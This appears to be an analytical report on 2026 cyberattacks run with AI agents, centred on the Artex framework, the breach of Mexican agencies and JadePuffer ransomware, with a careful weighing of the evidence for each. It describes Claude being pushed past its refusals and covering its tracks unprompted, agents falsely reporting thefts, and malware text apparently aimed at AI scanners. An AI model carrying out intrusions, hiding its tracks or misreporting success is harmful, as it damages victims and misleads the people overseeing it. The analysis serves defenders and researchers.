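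These databases contained the operators' instructions, the models in use and the steps the agents took. Gibson (2026) gives a fuller account of Check Point's findings in *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* and reports that the operators typed very little. They often set a goal and left the agents to pursue it, returning mainly to check progress or ask whether the agents had broken into a target. They occasionally changed the priorities.

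The agents did most of the work of finding and exploiting flaws. They became able to run their own code on some victims' servers, and they found open databases and cloud account credentials. In one case, without an operator proposing it, they identified and carried out a supply-chain attack, which compromises a supplier to reach its customers.

Most of the campaigns were opportunistic attempts to make money. The agents attacked cryptocurrency and payment services, gambling sites, and grey-market businesses that sign iPhone apps. The operators' goals included stealing cryptocurrency, taking over gaming accounts and knocking gambling sites offline. Some of these victims probably had reasons not to report a breach to the police or the public, so the attacks might never have become known without the open databases.

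The databases are better evidence of autonomy than Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90% for the 2025 espionage campaign, which rested largely on the speed and volume of requests. In an Artex database, researchers can separate what a person typed from what the agents wrote, and in many of these campaigns the person typed almost nothing after the goal. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, concluded from his company's own investigation that frameworks like Artex now support sustained operations "that run with minimal human intervention" (quoted by Greig).

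If an operator took a password that the agents had found and used it by hand in another program, Artex's databases would not record it. Humans could therefore have done more of the work than the few typed instructions suggest, particularly near the end of an attack, which is also when humans were most involved in Anthropic's cases.

### 400,791 messages and no income

In one cryptocurrency campaign, the operator gave Artex 292 goals and no further instructions. The agents produced 400,791 messages, about 1,370 per goal, and recorded 230 findings. According to Check Point, the campaign earned the attacker no money.

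The message count shows that agents can keep working for a very long time without human input, but it is a poor measure of how much they accomplished. Agents write messages when they plan, request a tool, or pass results to one another, and a stuck agent can write as many as one that is making progress.

There were 230 findings for 292 goals, so at least 62 goals produced none, assuming each finding belongs to a single goal. The agents wrote about 1,740 messages per finding. Some findings were serious flaws, but a thief gains nothing from a flaw until someone uses it to reach money or something that can be sold.

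Check Point found that the agents sometimes mistook a successful API reply for a successful theft of cryptocurrency. An API is the interface through which one program sends requests to another, and a successful reply may mean only that the service received a valid request. The service can still reject the transfer later, hold it for review, or have no funds to send.

This mistake is surprising because cryptocurrency theft is one of the easier crimes to verify. The public blockchain shows whether the coins have reached the thief's address. The errors suggest that an agent can misjudge its success even when a clear test exists.

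False success cannot fully explain the $0, though, because an agent that wrongly believes it has stolen money has already failed to steal it for some other reason. The false belief then removes the agent's reason to try again, as in the 20-step example in the first section, and misleads an operator who only asks for occasional updates. The original failures could have many causes. For example, the agents may have found flaws in servers that held no funds, or defences may have stopped them before they reached the wallets.

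The campaign may also have been less of a failure than it looks. If Check Point took the $0 from the console's records, the figure would leave out any money the operator made elsewhere, such as by selling a finding or exploiting it by hand. Victims can also have losses even when the attacker earns nothing, because a company whose cloud credentials leak has to replace them and investigate.

A campaign that earns nothing may also cost the attacker very little if it runs on stolen credentials. Amazon found attackers using Artex to steal credentials for AI models on a large scale. It described the operation as self-sustaining because the attackers used the stolen keys to run the models that searched for more keys. If such an attacker wasted 400,000 messages, the owners of the keys would be billed for them. In the same investigation, Amazon found a campaign that used live deepfakes against the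 identity checks of cryptocurrency exchanges. Those checks also make it harder to cash out stolen funds.

### How typical are ten careless operators?

Check Point could read only the consoles whose operators had left their databases open by mistake. These were ten of 2,557 systems, or about 0.4%, and they are not a random sample. An operator who makes that mistake may be a beginner, and may also be worse at picking targets and noticing when an agent is wrong. Experienced groups are more likely to hide their consoles altogether. For both reasons, the $0 campaign may understate what skilled operators could earn with Artex.

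The databases may also make unattended operation look more common than it is, because an operator who does not bother to secure a server may not bother to supervise agents either. The records establish that agents can run for a long time on an initial goal, but they are much weaker evidence about how most Artex users work.

A careless attacker can still do a lot of damage. The person who attacked the South Korean banks also left files open to anyone who found the right server, but succeeded in stealing data.

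### The South Korean banks

The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) dates the breaches to between late September and early October. The victims included Shinhan Bank, KB Kookmin Bank and Hana Bank. According to the FBI, the attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. Some of the attacks also exposed credit card details or caused outages.

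CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) reports that the company found the attacker's servers. Open folders on them held Artex configuration files and session histories and memory files from Claude Code. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026), which relays reporting by BleepingComputer, says the targets in these files overlapped with the known victims, which allowed a high-confidence link to the breaches.

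Several headlines said the attacker used Claude, which may be misleading because Claude Code is a framework that can run other companies' models. CrowdStrike found that Artex mainly used a DeepSeek model, and that the attacker also ran Claude Code sessions on the Chinese model GLM-5.3 and on xAI's Grok 4.6. It is unclear which model the other sessions used. Sessions on GLM or Grok would not have appeared in Anthropic's records of Claude's activity. The attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller, which would have made it harder for DeepSeek to identify the customer.

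Who breached the banks is also uncertain. CrowdStrike named a possible suspect, a 26-year-old in China's Guangdong province, but could not confirm the connection (Stanciuc, 2026, *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*). If one person did breach several large banks in about two weeks, which is so far only a possibility, that would strongly support the FBI's view that Artex lets small groups run several intrusions at once.

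The FBI calls the attacks financially motivated, but the attacker's records reportedly contained no specific plan to make money from the data. That doesn't rule out a financial motive, since a thief can steal data first and look for a buyer later. There is evidence that the best-known Artex theft outside espionage harmed bank customers, but none so far that the attacker profited from it.

### The ConnectWise compromise

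ConnectWise sells software that IT firms use to manage their customers' systems. Its Cloud Backup product had permission to enter customers' Microsoft 365 accounts, which made it valuable to anyone wanting to reach many organisations through one supplier. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the attack on Cloud Backup to Storm-0940, Microsoft's name for a hacking group aligned with the Chinese state.

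The FBI wrote that the compromise "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants" (a tenant is one organisation's separate area within Microsoft's cloud). According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Links ConnectWise Cloud Backup Compromise to AI-Assisted Attacks* (2026), Microsoft concluded only that the group had *attempted* to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants with the backup product's stolen identities. Microsoft runs the sign-in system, so its wording is the safer guide, and the attackers probably entered fewer tenants than that.

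Kapko (2026) reports in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* that the attempts came at 2,900 a minute. At that rate, trying every tenant once takes about 47 seconds. The rate shows the scale of the attack, but it is little evidence of what the agents contributed, since an ordinary script can also send thousands of sign-in requests a minute.

The rest of the campaign provides better evidence of the agents' contribution. Storm-0940 had used Artex against hundreds of organisations since September, and in several cases it gained privileged access, the wide permissions of an administrator, less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. To do this, an attacker has to solve a series of different problems in an unfamiliar network, which a fixed script handles badly. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison to skilled human teams,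 who can also move fast when they find a careless setting, and the three-hour cases are the quickest ones, not the average.

Microsoft also acknowledged that most of the group's attempts failed. But the group had hundreds of targets, so a low success rate was enough. Microsoft said the group gained lasting privileged access "at many organizations in a brief time" (quoted in Greig, 2026, *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*).

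ConnectWise suspended the backup service. Its technology chief, David Raissipour, said the company was helping thousands of affected partners (Haranas, 2026, *ConnectWise CTO On Cloud Backup Cyberattack*). The suspension affected them even if nobody had entered their accounts, so the figure of 2,250 tenants understates the disruption.

Other spies also use Artex. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a group that combined it with DeepSeek and another commercial model to attack several high-value targets. The difference between these groups and the cryptocurrency thief is probably the people using the framework rather than the framework itself, and spies do not need the agents to turn access into money.

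### The breaches at American agencies

The most prominent reported Artex attack is also among the least documented. *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), a New York Times article of 24 November published in The Straits Times, describes a breach that affected the CIA and two other American intelligence agencies, citing officials and others who asked for anonymity. The hackers entered a system for analysing public and commercially available material and reached some unclassified information, but no classified material. Some of the sources believed the hackers had used Artex.

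CyberScoop confirmed the breach through its own source. But neither the CIA nor the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had confirmed the link to Artex or said who was responsible by 25 November, according to ThreatRoundup's *Hackers Hit the CIA’s Unclassified Open-Source Intel System* (2026).

By early December officials were more confident. They told the New York Times that hackers tied to China were most likely behind several recent breaches of government networks and had used Artex in them (Constantin, 2026, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*). Some officials and experts thought the same hackers had probably also entered the Department of Agriculture's systems and the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police forces across the country share. It was still unclear how significant the breaches were.

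Part of the early case against China was weak. Investigators counted the use of Artex among the signs pointing to China, but by late November anyone could download the framework, which was also available in English. The officials' later confidence may rest on better evidence that they have not published. Until they publish it, the link between Artex and these agencies is a plausible official judgement that deserves less weight than Microsoft's detailed report on Storm-0940.

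### One operator's refusals

Artex needs an outside model, so the companies that supply models have a chance to interrupt its attacks. Most operators in Check Point's sample avoided the strictest suppliers. Chinese models dominated, with DeepSeek's Flash family the most common, and operators had set up American models on only three of the ten systems. The FBI attributes the Flash models' popularity to their balance of capability and cost, and to the lack of visible refusals when attackers used them.

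Check Point saw safeguards intervene in only one situation, when an operator was using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models.

Claude refused to keep helping, as Anthropic intended, but the campaign continued because the operator of a framework like Artex can replace the model. How much such a refusal protects victims depends on how much worse the replacement is. The refusal does some good if the second model finds far fewer flaws, but if that model is nearly as capable, the main effect is to move the attack to a company that watches less closely. One case cannot show which outcome is more common, and even determining which occurred here would require comparing the operator's results before and after the switch.

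Refusals can also make a provider's records look more reassuring than the wider situation is. After the switch, Anthropic would have seen only that the attempt stopped. It found that nobody had used its most capable model families for malicious hacking, but this may be partly because attackers went elsewhere. Sending them elsewhere would still help if those models are much better at hacking than the alternatives.

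Stricter safeguards at a few companies therefore have limited effect. They work best against attackers who need the strongest model or lack the patience to set up another one. Artex makes switching models easier because it already supports models from many suppliers.

### What the withdrawal achieved

Artex kept spreading after its developer withdrew the code on 8 October. Researchers at the security company Intezer searched internet scans from 1 June to 24 November and found 8,427 exposed consoles, The Hacker News reports. Of these, 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the withdrawal. Fewer than ten new consoles appeared each week in August, compared with 900 to 1,300 a week after the withdrawal. About 4,200 consoles were online in the last week of the study.

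Copies were easy to find. Someone put an English translation on GitHub the day the original disappeared, and by 24 November it had nearly 18,500 stars, roughly ten times as many as the original received in its first ten weeks. Several people distributing the framework spoke to the news site 404 Media for *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (Cox, 2026). The FBI also lists renamed versions, archived copies and a commercial edition.

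The count is by internet address, so a console that moves to a new server is counted twice. Many consoles also belong to researchers and lawful testers, so the count doesn't measure the number of criminals. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* describes an earlier survey of more than 1,400 exposed systems, which found at least a tenth of them alongside other malicious tools. That is at best a rough indication of hostile use, since lawful testers use many of the same tools.

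Many users may also have tried Artex out of curiosity and lost interest. The median console stayed reachable for only eight days, but this probably understates how long people kept using it, because the study could observe consoles that appeared near its end only briefly. Of all the consoles, 1,458 (17%) stayed up for at least 30 days. Judging by the reported weekly rates, that is between a third and a half of those that appeared early enough to reach 30 days.

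The numbers do not show that the withdrawal caused Artex's growth, though The Hacker News writes that it was supposed to slow Artex down and that "the opposite happened." Use was already rising quickly. There were few consoles in August, so most of the 831 that appeared before the withdrawal must have appeared in September and the first week of October. CrowdStrike's report on the South Korean banks came out one day before the withdrawal, and the news coverage that followed would have attracted new users anyway. Artex might have spread even faster if the original had stayed online.

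The count does show that the withdrawal came too late to make Artex scarce. Removing a popular open-source project does not delete existing copies, and people who have the code can keep improving and renaming it. A withdrawal in August, when few people were running the tool, might have had a better chance of working, but the developer had less reason then to think it necessary. Even a complete withdrawal would have left attackers with similar frameworks, such as PentAGI and HexStrike AI.

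Artex's agents send a great deal of traffic, much of which can set off defenders' alarms. Joe Lin, who runs the American hacking firm Twenty, told Nextgov/FCW that its users give up stealth and depth for speed. In KJLH's *What is ARTEX* (2026), Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike and Guillaume Valadon of the security company GitGuardian explain that Artex mostly exploits old flaws. Routine fixes for known weaknesses would therefore block many of its attacks.

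The security company Tracebit ran Artex 59 times in a cloud environment that contained canaries, decoys that no legitimate user has reason to touch. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports that every run set off at least one canary, and most runs did so within five minutes. Tracebit has a commercial interest in this result because it sells canaries, and its test environment may have been easier to watch than a large company's network. An early alarm helps only if somebody acts on it before the agents reach their target, and the FBI warns that Artex may leave defenders little time.

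## Other records recovered from attackers' servers

Attackers other than Artex users have also left their records where others could read them. On several other servers, researchers found instructions to a model, the commands that followed and stolen data together. Neither an AI company nor a victim normally sees all three.

Records from an attacker's servers are most useful when the attacker used more than one model. In a breach of Mexican government agencies, the attacker gave different jobs to Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The attacker's servers held records of both models' work, while each company could at best have seen its own model's part, and each agency only the damage to its own systems.

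These servers may also hold the only evidence that an attack used AI. All the operations in Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) were discovered through attackers' mistakes or an AI company's monitoring, not the victims' own defences. Researchers have also found logs on attackers' personal machines. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses prompts that Cisco's Talos research group collected from machines running Claude Code, Gemini and other coding tools.

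An AI model wrote much of the text in the recovered records and may have reported successes that never happened. A folder of stolen files is better evidence of a break-in, but the files may come from an older theft or from an attack that didn't use AI.

### The breach of nine Mexican agencies

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, someone broke into nine Mexican government agencies with the help of Claude Code and GPT-4.1. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, discovered the breach by finding the attacker's conversations with Claude accessible online, according to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government*. Gambit published its first findings in February and a full technical report in April, which Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, cites as *The AI-Assisted Breach of Mexico's Government Infrastructure*.

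Claude Code mapped networks, wrote exploits and gained wider permissions on the agencies' live systems. GPT-4.1 analysed data from the captured servers, and the operator used its conclusions to set Claude new tasks. Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* quotes Gambit's strategy chief, Curtis Simpson, as saying that this analysis produced thousands of reports, which gave "the human operator" the next targets to attack and the credentials to use. The models therefore proposed targets inside the networks, but a person decided whether to follow the advice.

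According to Check Point Research, the operator gave Claude 1,088 instructions over 34 sessions, and Claude executed 5,317 commands, or about 4.9 per instruction. The operator gave about 32 instructions per session, so they were clearly not leaving Claude to work overnight on a single goal.

After gaining full control of a civil registry server, Claude collected stored password data and covered its tracks, although no instruction in that session asked it to. Those steps were consistent with general guidance that the operator had supplied earlier, so the operator still influenced them. Claude had initially refused requests that it recognised as hacking, but the operator eventually got it to comply.

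Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* reports that Claude ran around 75% of the remote commands. If the 5,317 commands are that 75%, the total was about 7,090, and the operator or some other program ran the remaining 1,770 or so. Anthropic's estimate for the 2025 espionage campaign was higher, at 80 to 90%, but it measured tactical work rather than commands, so the two figures do not show that the Mexican operator did more by hand.

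Check Point Research and Hackread describe a single operator, whereas Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* describes a small group. Conversation logs can show that all the instructions came from one workspace, but several people could have taken turns using it. The number of people matters for estimating uplift, since nine agencies in about seven weeks is a much more surprising result for one person than for a team.

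The reported number of agencies also varies. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools*, a Thai government summary of Gambit's February findings, gives at least ten, including a financial institution. Counting that institution as an agency may explain the difference.

### How much the Mexican attacker stole

The best-known figure is 195 million taxpayer records, which exceeds Mexico's population of about 130 million. Valverde (2026), in *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government*, explains that the records cover entities as well as individuals. Live Science adds 15.5 million vehicle registrations, which brings the total to about 210 million. The total of some 400 million sometimes given for the breach must include other kinds of records. One person can be counted several times, as a taxpayer, a car owner and an entry in the civil registry.

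Valverde reports that the attacker took 150 gigabytes, which gives a rough idea of how much each record could hold. If all of the data were taxpayer records, they would average about 770 bytes each, enough for a name, a tax number and an address but not for a detailed tax history. With 400 million records, the average would fall to 375 bytes. Each record could hold more if the data was compressed, and the 150-gigabyte figure is an early one.

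According to Expert Insights, the attacker accessed the 195 million records at the tax authority and built a tool for looking up government data in real time. With that tool, the attacker may not have needed to download the whole database to expose a person's record. "Exposed" is therefore a safer word than "stolen" for the largest totals.

Mexico's tax authority and its national electoral institute both dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media. Their denials deserve some weight because the agencies are best placed to compare the supposedly stolen records with their own databases. But an agency could deny a breach in good faith because it hadn't noticed the intruder, or have reasons to keep quiet about one it had noticed. Gambit also had an interest in the story, because publicity is valuable to a young security company. It had announced $61 million in funding shortly before it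 published.

Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved, according to Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*. The company would have had little reason to ban the accounts if it had found no sign of the attack in its own logs, so the bans are good evidence that the attacker used Claude, but not of how much data the attacker took from the agencies.

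Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, examined 350 files from the intrusion at Monterrey's water utility. Most were malicious scripts written by AI, according to Small Wars Journal's *Dragos Documents First LLM-Assisted Strike on Water Infrastructure in Mexico* (2026). SOCRadar lists the utility's losses as about 3,500 procurement records and 5,000 records of suppliers' bids. These are office files, although the word "strike" in the title may suggest an attack on the water supply.

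OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) classifies the breach as an incident that occurred, despite the denials. The classification adds little independent support, because the entry relies on the published report and on expert analysis of it. The breach very probably happened, and the operator very probably used Claude for much of it. Claims about what the attacker took from the tax authority and the electoral institute depend mainly on Gambit's own account.

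### exploit_agent

In November 2026, Google reported an attack system that apparently ran without the constant typing seen in Mexico. Its researchers found the system on an exposed server and called it exploit_agent. When the makers of popular web applications published security fixes, the system identified the flaw each one repaired, wrote an exploit and used it against websites that had not yet installed the fix. Attackers can keep using such flaws until site owners update, although the flaws are not zero-days because the maker has already fixed them.

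*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) quotes Google's statement that attackers automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time." The published evidence for this has two main parts. The software could launch an attack without requesting approval, according to Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026). The same server also held data from victims, which suggests that the operator was attacking real organisations and not only testing.

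Neither part is a record of one attack from beginning to end. The software did not need a person to approve an exploit, but someone may still have been watching or stepping in. The victims' data may not have come from this software, because the server also held separate scripts for guessing passwords and for installing web shells, hidden programs that give an intruder control of a website. One script removed web shells that rival attackers had left. Google has presumably seen more than it published. Its analyst Kelli Vanderlee told Information Age that the attacker had automated the whole process up to unauthorised access to organisations, which suggests that some of the exploits worked.

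Otto says AI ran the attack "end-to-end", with no human at any stage. Google's quoted statement is narrower, covering only two of the five stages of an intrusion: finding a flaw and entering through it. It is less clear whether an agent or a person ran the scripts for exploring captured systems, and who decided what to do with the stolen data. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, was more careful than Otto, telling Information Age that the system was set up to go from a published fix to "an attempted break-in" without a person steering each step.

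A person certainly prepared the system. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes a Russian comment in a settings file that told whoever installed the software to enter access keys "right here, not in the chat." Comments like this are also why the attackers are described as Russian-speaking, though Google named no group. The victims' data appeared to come from French websites in media, entertainment and education. The operator may have chosen these sites, or the sites may have used software for which the system had found an exploit.

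Riley presents exploit_agent as a change from September, when Google had not seen fully autonomous attacks on real targets. The change is somewhat smaller than this suggests because, in CyberInsider's account, Google's September caution concerned the discovery and exploitation of zero-days. Attackers can use a published fix to locate a known flaw, but to find a zero-day they have to search an entire program for a mistake that may not exist. For this reason, Google thinks attackers may find it more efficient to use models on known flaws. The November case shows that a system can attack known flaws unattended, but it does not establish whether criminals have done the same with unknown ones.

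*Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) points out that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked. Without that number and the number of attempts, nobody outside Google can estimate the system's success rate. The operator may not have cared much about the success rate if each further attempt cost almost nothing.

Google also reported that some AI-written exploits failed, though the published accounts do not link those failures to exploit_agent. Fixes for two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind many websites, came out on 21 October, and hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. These exploits may be worse than the ones exploit_agent used, because someone who posts an exploit online may never have tried it, while a system that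 attacks websites can test its exploits on its targets.

Like Artex's agents, these unattended systems leave many traces, which for now makes them easier to detect. An operator who is not watching cannot call off an attack that has just set off an alarm. Matthews reports that Google expects the tools to become harder to detect, and quotes Google's John Hultquist, who described attackers as mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and at a larger scale. Routine fixes therefore help here as they do against Artex, although owners may soon have to install them within hours.

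### Recon and Bissa Scanner

Some attackers use agents to gather credentials rather than to break into organisations one by one. In September 2026, Google reported on an exposed server hosting a platform called Recon. According to CyberInsider, files on the server held instructions, background knowledge and memory for agents. When Google looked later, the platform had become a working dashboard that could sort and check more than 23,800 harvested secrets, including credentials for cloud and AI services.

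The operator evidently intended to collect credentials in bulk and find out which ones worked. The published figure does not show how many of the secrets were valid, and lists like this usually contain expired keys, duplicates and passwords for test accounts. Even if only one in twenty worked, the operator would have had nearly 1,200 ways into other people's accounts. It is unclear whether anyone used the credentials.

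It is also unclear how many of the secrets the agents collected. The agent files and the secrets were on the same platform, but an ordinary scanner can also harvest exposed credentials.

In April 2026, researchers found Bissa Scanner, a platform for mass attacks, on another exposed server. It had run since September 2025 and scanned millions of websites, with more than 900 confirmed break-ins. Check Point Research places the AI "one step back" from the exploitation. A conventional program carried out the attacks, while Claude Code and a second agent tool helped the operator understand and repair that program, improve data collection and decide which victims to prioritize.

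Recovered servers are valuable partly because investigators can use them to tell these roles apart. Someone who found only the 900 break-ins and the operator's Claude sessions might well have concluded that Claude had broken into 900 websites.

### CyberStrikeAI and two other attackers in Japan

*ARTEXだけではない* ("Not only Artex", 2026), by the security company Trend Micro, examines three exposed servers whose operators were all attacking organisations in Japan. It makes the same kind of distinction based on how the attackers used AI. One attack was AI-driven, one was AI-assisted, and one had only limited help from AI. Trend Micro found no evidence that the same person ran any two of the attacks.

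The AI-driven attacker used CyberStrikeAI, an open-source penetration testing tool that had appeared in an earlier campaign against network devices. The tool divides the work among 44 agents. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) lists the intended stages, from reconnaissance through exploitation and data theft to an automatic report. The agents could also produce fake login pages in Japanese.

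The platform is known only to have carried out "validation activity", which means checking whether a suspected flaw is real. It did this in a short period in October 2026 against at least 19 identifiable organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan. The server held a report on each organisation, all in the same format and with an index of evidence.

Some of the nineteen reports may not correspond to thefts, because a report can describe a flaw that the agents confirmed but never used, or one that they wrongly believed they had confirmed. The published figure counts organisations tested, and The Hacker News does not report how many had data stolen. The number of agents is even less informative, because several agents may be one model with different instructions, as in the Canadian test system described in the first section. It is unknown which model or models CyberStrikeAI was using here.

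The AI-assisted attack had more results that outsiders can identify. A person led it over 24 days in August and September, using a language model to speed up planning and tool-building. The attacker entered a digital map server that still had its default password and stole land and commercial records, Windows credentials and e-mail data. The attacker also looked for AI services to break into, apparently to get large amounts of computing power for models at low cost.

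In the third case, an experienced operator used AI only to develop tools and scripts. The operator ran at least six campaigns between January and October 2026, mostly targeting devices at the edge of company networks and exploiting publicly known flaws.

Trend Micro concludes that AI has given attackers more workers, but "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors." Its three cases support this but are a small sample. The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the probe has found around 1,000 suspected servers since October, most of them with tools such as Artex.

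### Comparing autonomy across the cases

The table places each attacker on the scale from the first section, according to the part of the operation for which there is evidence.

| Case | Position of the AI | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Mexican breach | Assistant that sometimes acted on its own | Gave 1,088 instructions and chose among the models' recommendations |
| exploit_agent | Goal-driven agent for finding flaws and entering | Installed the system; later involvement unknown |
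| Recon | Assistant or goal-driven agent; too little evidence to tell | Unknown |
| Bissa Scanner | Adviser or assistant, behind a conventional program | Ran the platform and acted on the results |
| CyberStrikeAI in Japan | Goal-driven agent by design | Supervision during the attacks unknown |
| Theft from the map server | Adviser | Led the attack |
| Attacks on network devices | Adviser, for building tools only | Ran the campaigns |

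exploit_agent is hard to place because it ran with little supervision but had a narrow job. As Google's findings describe it, the system repeated one sequence for each new fix. The Mexican operator's Claude sessions covered a much wider range of problems, in unfamiliar networks, but with a person close by. One system needed less human involvement and the other made more varied choices. A single scale cannot fully capture both.

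The more autonomous attacks in this group did not cause more harm. The clearest evidence of theft comes from attacks where people stayed closely involved, such as those in Mexico and on the map server, and Bissa Scanner's conventional program accounts for the most confirmed break-ins. This doesn't show that autonomy makes attackers less effective. Bissa Scanner had been running for months when researchers found it, whereas the evidence on CyberStrikeAI covers a short burst of activity. Thefts may also be easier to document when a person has sorted and labelled the results.

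The available figures cannot replace such judgements because they count different things. The Mexican logs give 4.9 commands per instruction, and the agents in Artex's cryptocurrency campaign wrote about 1,370 messages per goal. The second ratio is about 280 times the first, but this does not show that Artex was 280 times as autonomous, since one command can come with several messages.

Counting commands in every case would not solve the problem. Suppose an operator tells an agent to check 100 servers. One agent checks them one by one, issuing 100 commands, and scores 100. Another writes a short script that checks them all, runs it with a single command, and scores about 1, even though it did the same job with the same amount of supervision. Failed attempts also raise the score, so an agent that needs ten attempts at every step scores ten times as high as one that succeeds immediately.

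Instructions are just as uneven, since "Continue" and a page of detailed orders each count as one. Guidance that an operator writes once and an agent consults for weeks, as in the Mexican case, may count once or not at all. Because exploit_agent apparently needed no instructions after installation, its ratio would keep growing for as long as it ran.

An average also doesn't show how the work was distributed. The Mexican operator could have given 1,088 instructions that each led to about five commands, or 1,000 that led to one command each and 88 that led to about 49 each. The second case would be much more important to know about, because Claude would have handled some long stretches of the intrusion by itself, even though it mostly followed orders. In the first case, it would never have worked alone for long.

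Researchers with a complete log could count the steps an agent completed successfully between two human decisions, and note which decisions the person still made. The count would depend on what qualifies as a step, but failed attempts would no longer make an agent look more independent. Researchers would also need to check the agent's claims of success against the victim's systems, because records from the attacker's server alone can't show whether those claims are true.

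## Investigations at the organisations attacked

After a break-in, an organisation can see what the intruder did to its systems from its logs of commands and logins, and from any programs or ransom note the intruder left behind. If the intruder used an AI agent, the operator's instructions to it and the name of its model are usually on computers that belong to someone else. The organisation's investigators therefore have the best evidence of damage, but they must infer from the intruder's behaviour whether an agent was involved.

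### Signs of an agent

In late June 2026, the cloud security company Sysdig observed an attacker that it named JadePuffer. Sysdig calls the attack the first documented case of ransomware run from start to finish by an AI agent. Clark (2026), Sysdig's director of threat research, sets out the evidence in *JADEPUFFER*, which includes most of the signs that investigators look for.

Speed is one sign of an AI agent. The agent created an administrator account for itself on the victim's server, then failed to log in with it. It sent a correction 31 seconds later, and the next login worked. Clark argues that a person would need much longer to read the error, find its cause and write 15 lines of new code. That is convincing for a person working alone, but someone with a coding assistant could do it, because approving a model's proposed fix takes only a few seconds. Speed also can't rule out a script,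 which is faster still.

Recovery from errors is better evidence that an attack was not scripted. JadePuffer's corrections matched whatever had gone wrong. For example, when a server replied in an unexpected format, the next piece of code could read that format. One apt correction proves little, because a script's author can prepare for common errors, but a long series of them in an unfamiliar system is hard to explain as advance preparation.

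However, correcting an error does not prove that an agent understood its cause. In the 31-second case, the agent changed both the password and the method of storing it, so the successful login does not show that it knew which had caused the problem.

Investigators also look at comments, the explanatory notes in code. JadePuffer's code was full of them, including remarks on which databases were the most valuable. Language models write such comments by default, while people rarely annotate a command they will use only once. The comments therefore suggest that a model wrote the code, but they don't show whether an agent or a person ran it. A script that an attacker got from a chatbot and ran by hand would contain the same comments.

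Attackers can also delete comments or plant misleading text. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes malware containing text probably meant to stop AI security scanners from examining it. A model's own comments may also be false. According to one of JadePuffer's comments, the attacker had already backed up the victim's data to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of a backup.

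Finally, in sessions weeks apart, the agent read ordinary prose that someone had planted on a target and acted on it in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text. A person would also have understood the text, but a conventional scanner would not.

The speed makes a person typing alone unlikely, and the comprehension and varied corrections make a script unlikely. Together they are strong evidence that a model was writing code during the attack. They are weaker evidence that nobody was supervising it, because a person who quickly approves each step leaves almost the same traces in the victim's logs. Days of uninterrupted activity would be stronger evidence that the model was unsupervised, but Clark says only that more than 600 pieces of code ran in "a compressed window".

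The planted text also suggests that the first machine the agent entered was a decoy set up to attract attackers, although Sysdig does not say so. If it was, Sysdig had better records of the attack than most victims will have.

### What JadePuffer's operator supplied

The agent entered the first machine through a known flaw in Langflow, a free tool for building AI applications. It searched that machine for credentials, explored the surrounding network, and attacked the operation's real target, a company's database server. After taking control of the server's configuration service, it encrypted 1,342 settings, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It then began deleting whole databases. None of the individual techniques was new, and some of the weaknesses had been publicly known for at least five years.

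Clark said in CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* that the model's own decisions had driven the attack "end-to-end". He also said that a human had set up the operation, provided its servers and chosen the victim. Both statements can be true only if the attack is counted as starting after the human had done these things.

The agent also had a great advantage in the attack that Sysdig observed, because it did not have to work out how to get into its main target. It logged in to the victim's database with full administrator rights, using credentials that Sysdig never saw it collect. CyberScoop infers that a person had obtained them in an earlier break-in, but Clark reports only that their origin is unknown. The operator might have bought them, or an agent might have found them in an earlier session.

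On the scale from the first section, JadePuffer's AI was probably a goal-driven agent, but it is unknown how closely anybody watched it. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, Scholes (2026) reports that Aaron Walton of the security company Expel is more sceptical. Walton points out that a human still directed the model, and thinks that person was distinctly unskilled.

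The model behind the agent is also unknown. CyberScoop reports evidence that the attack used several models, and mentions keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini. Clark's report, however, lists these keys among the things the agent searched for on the first machine. Searching for a company's key doesn't show that the agent was already using that company's model.

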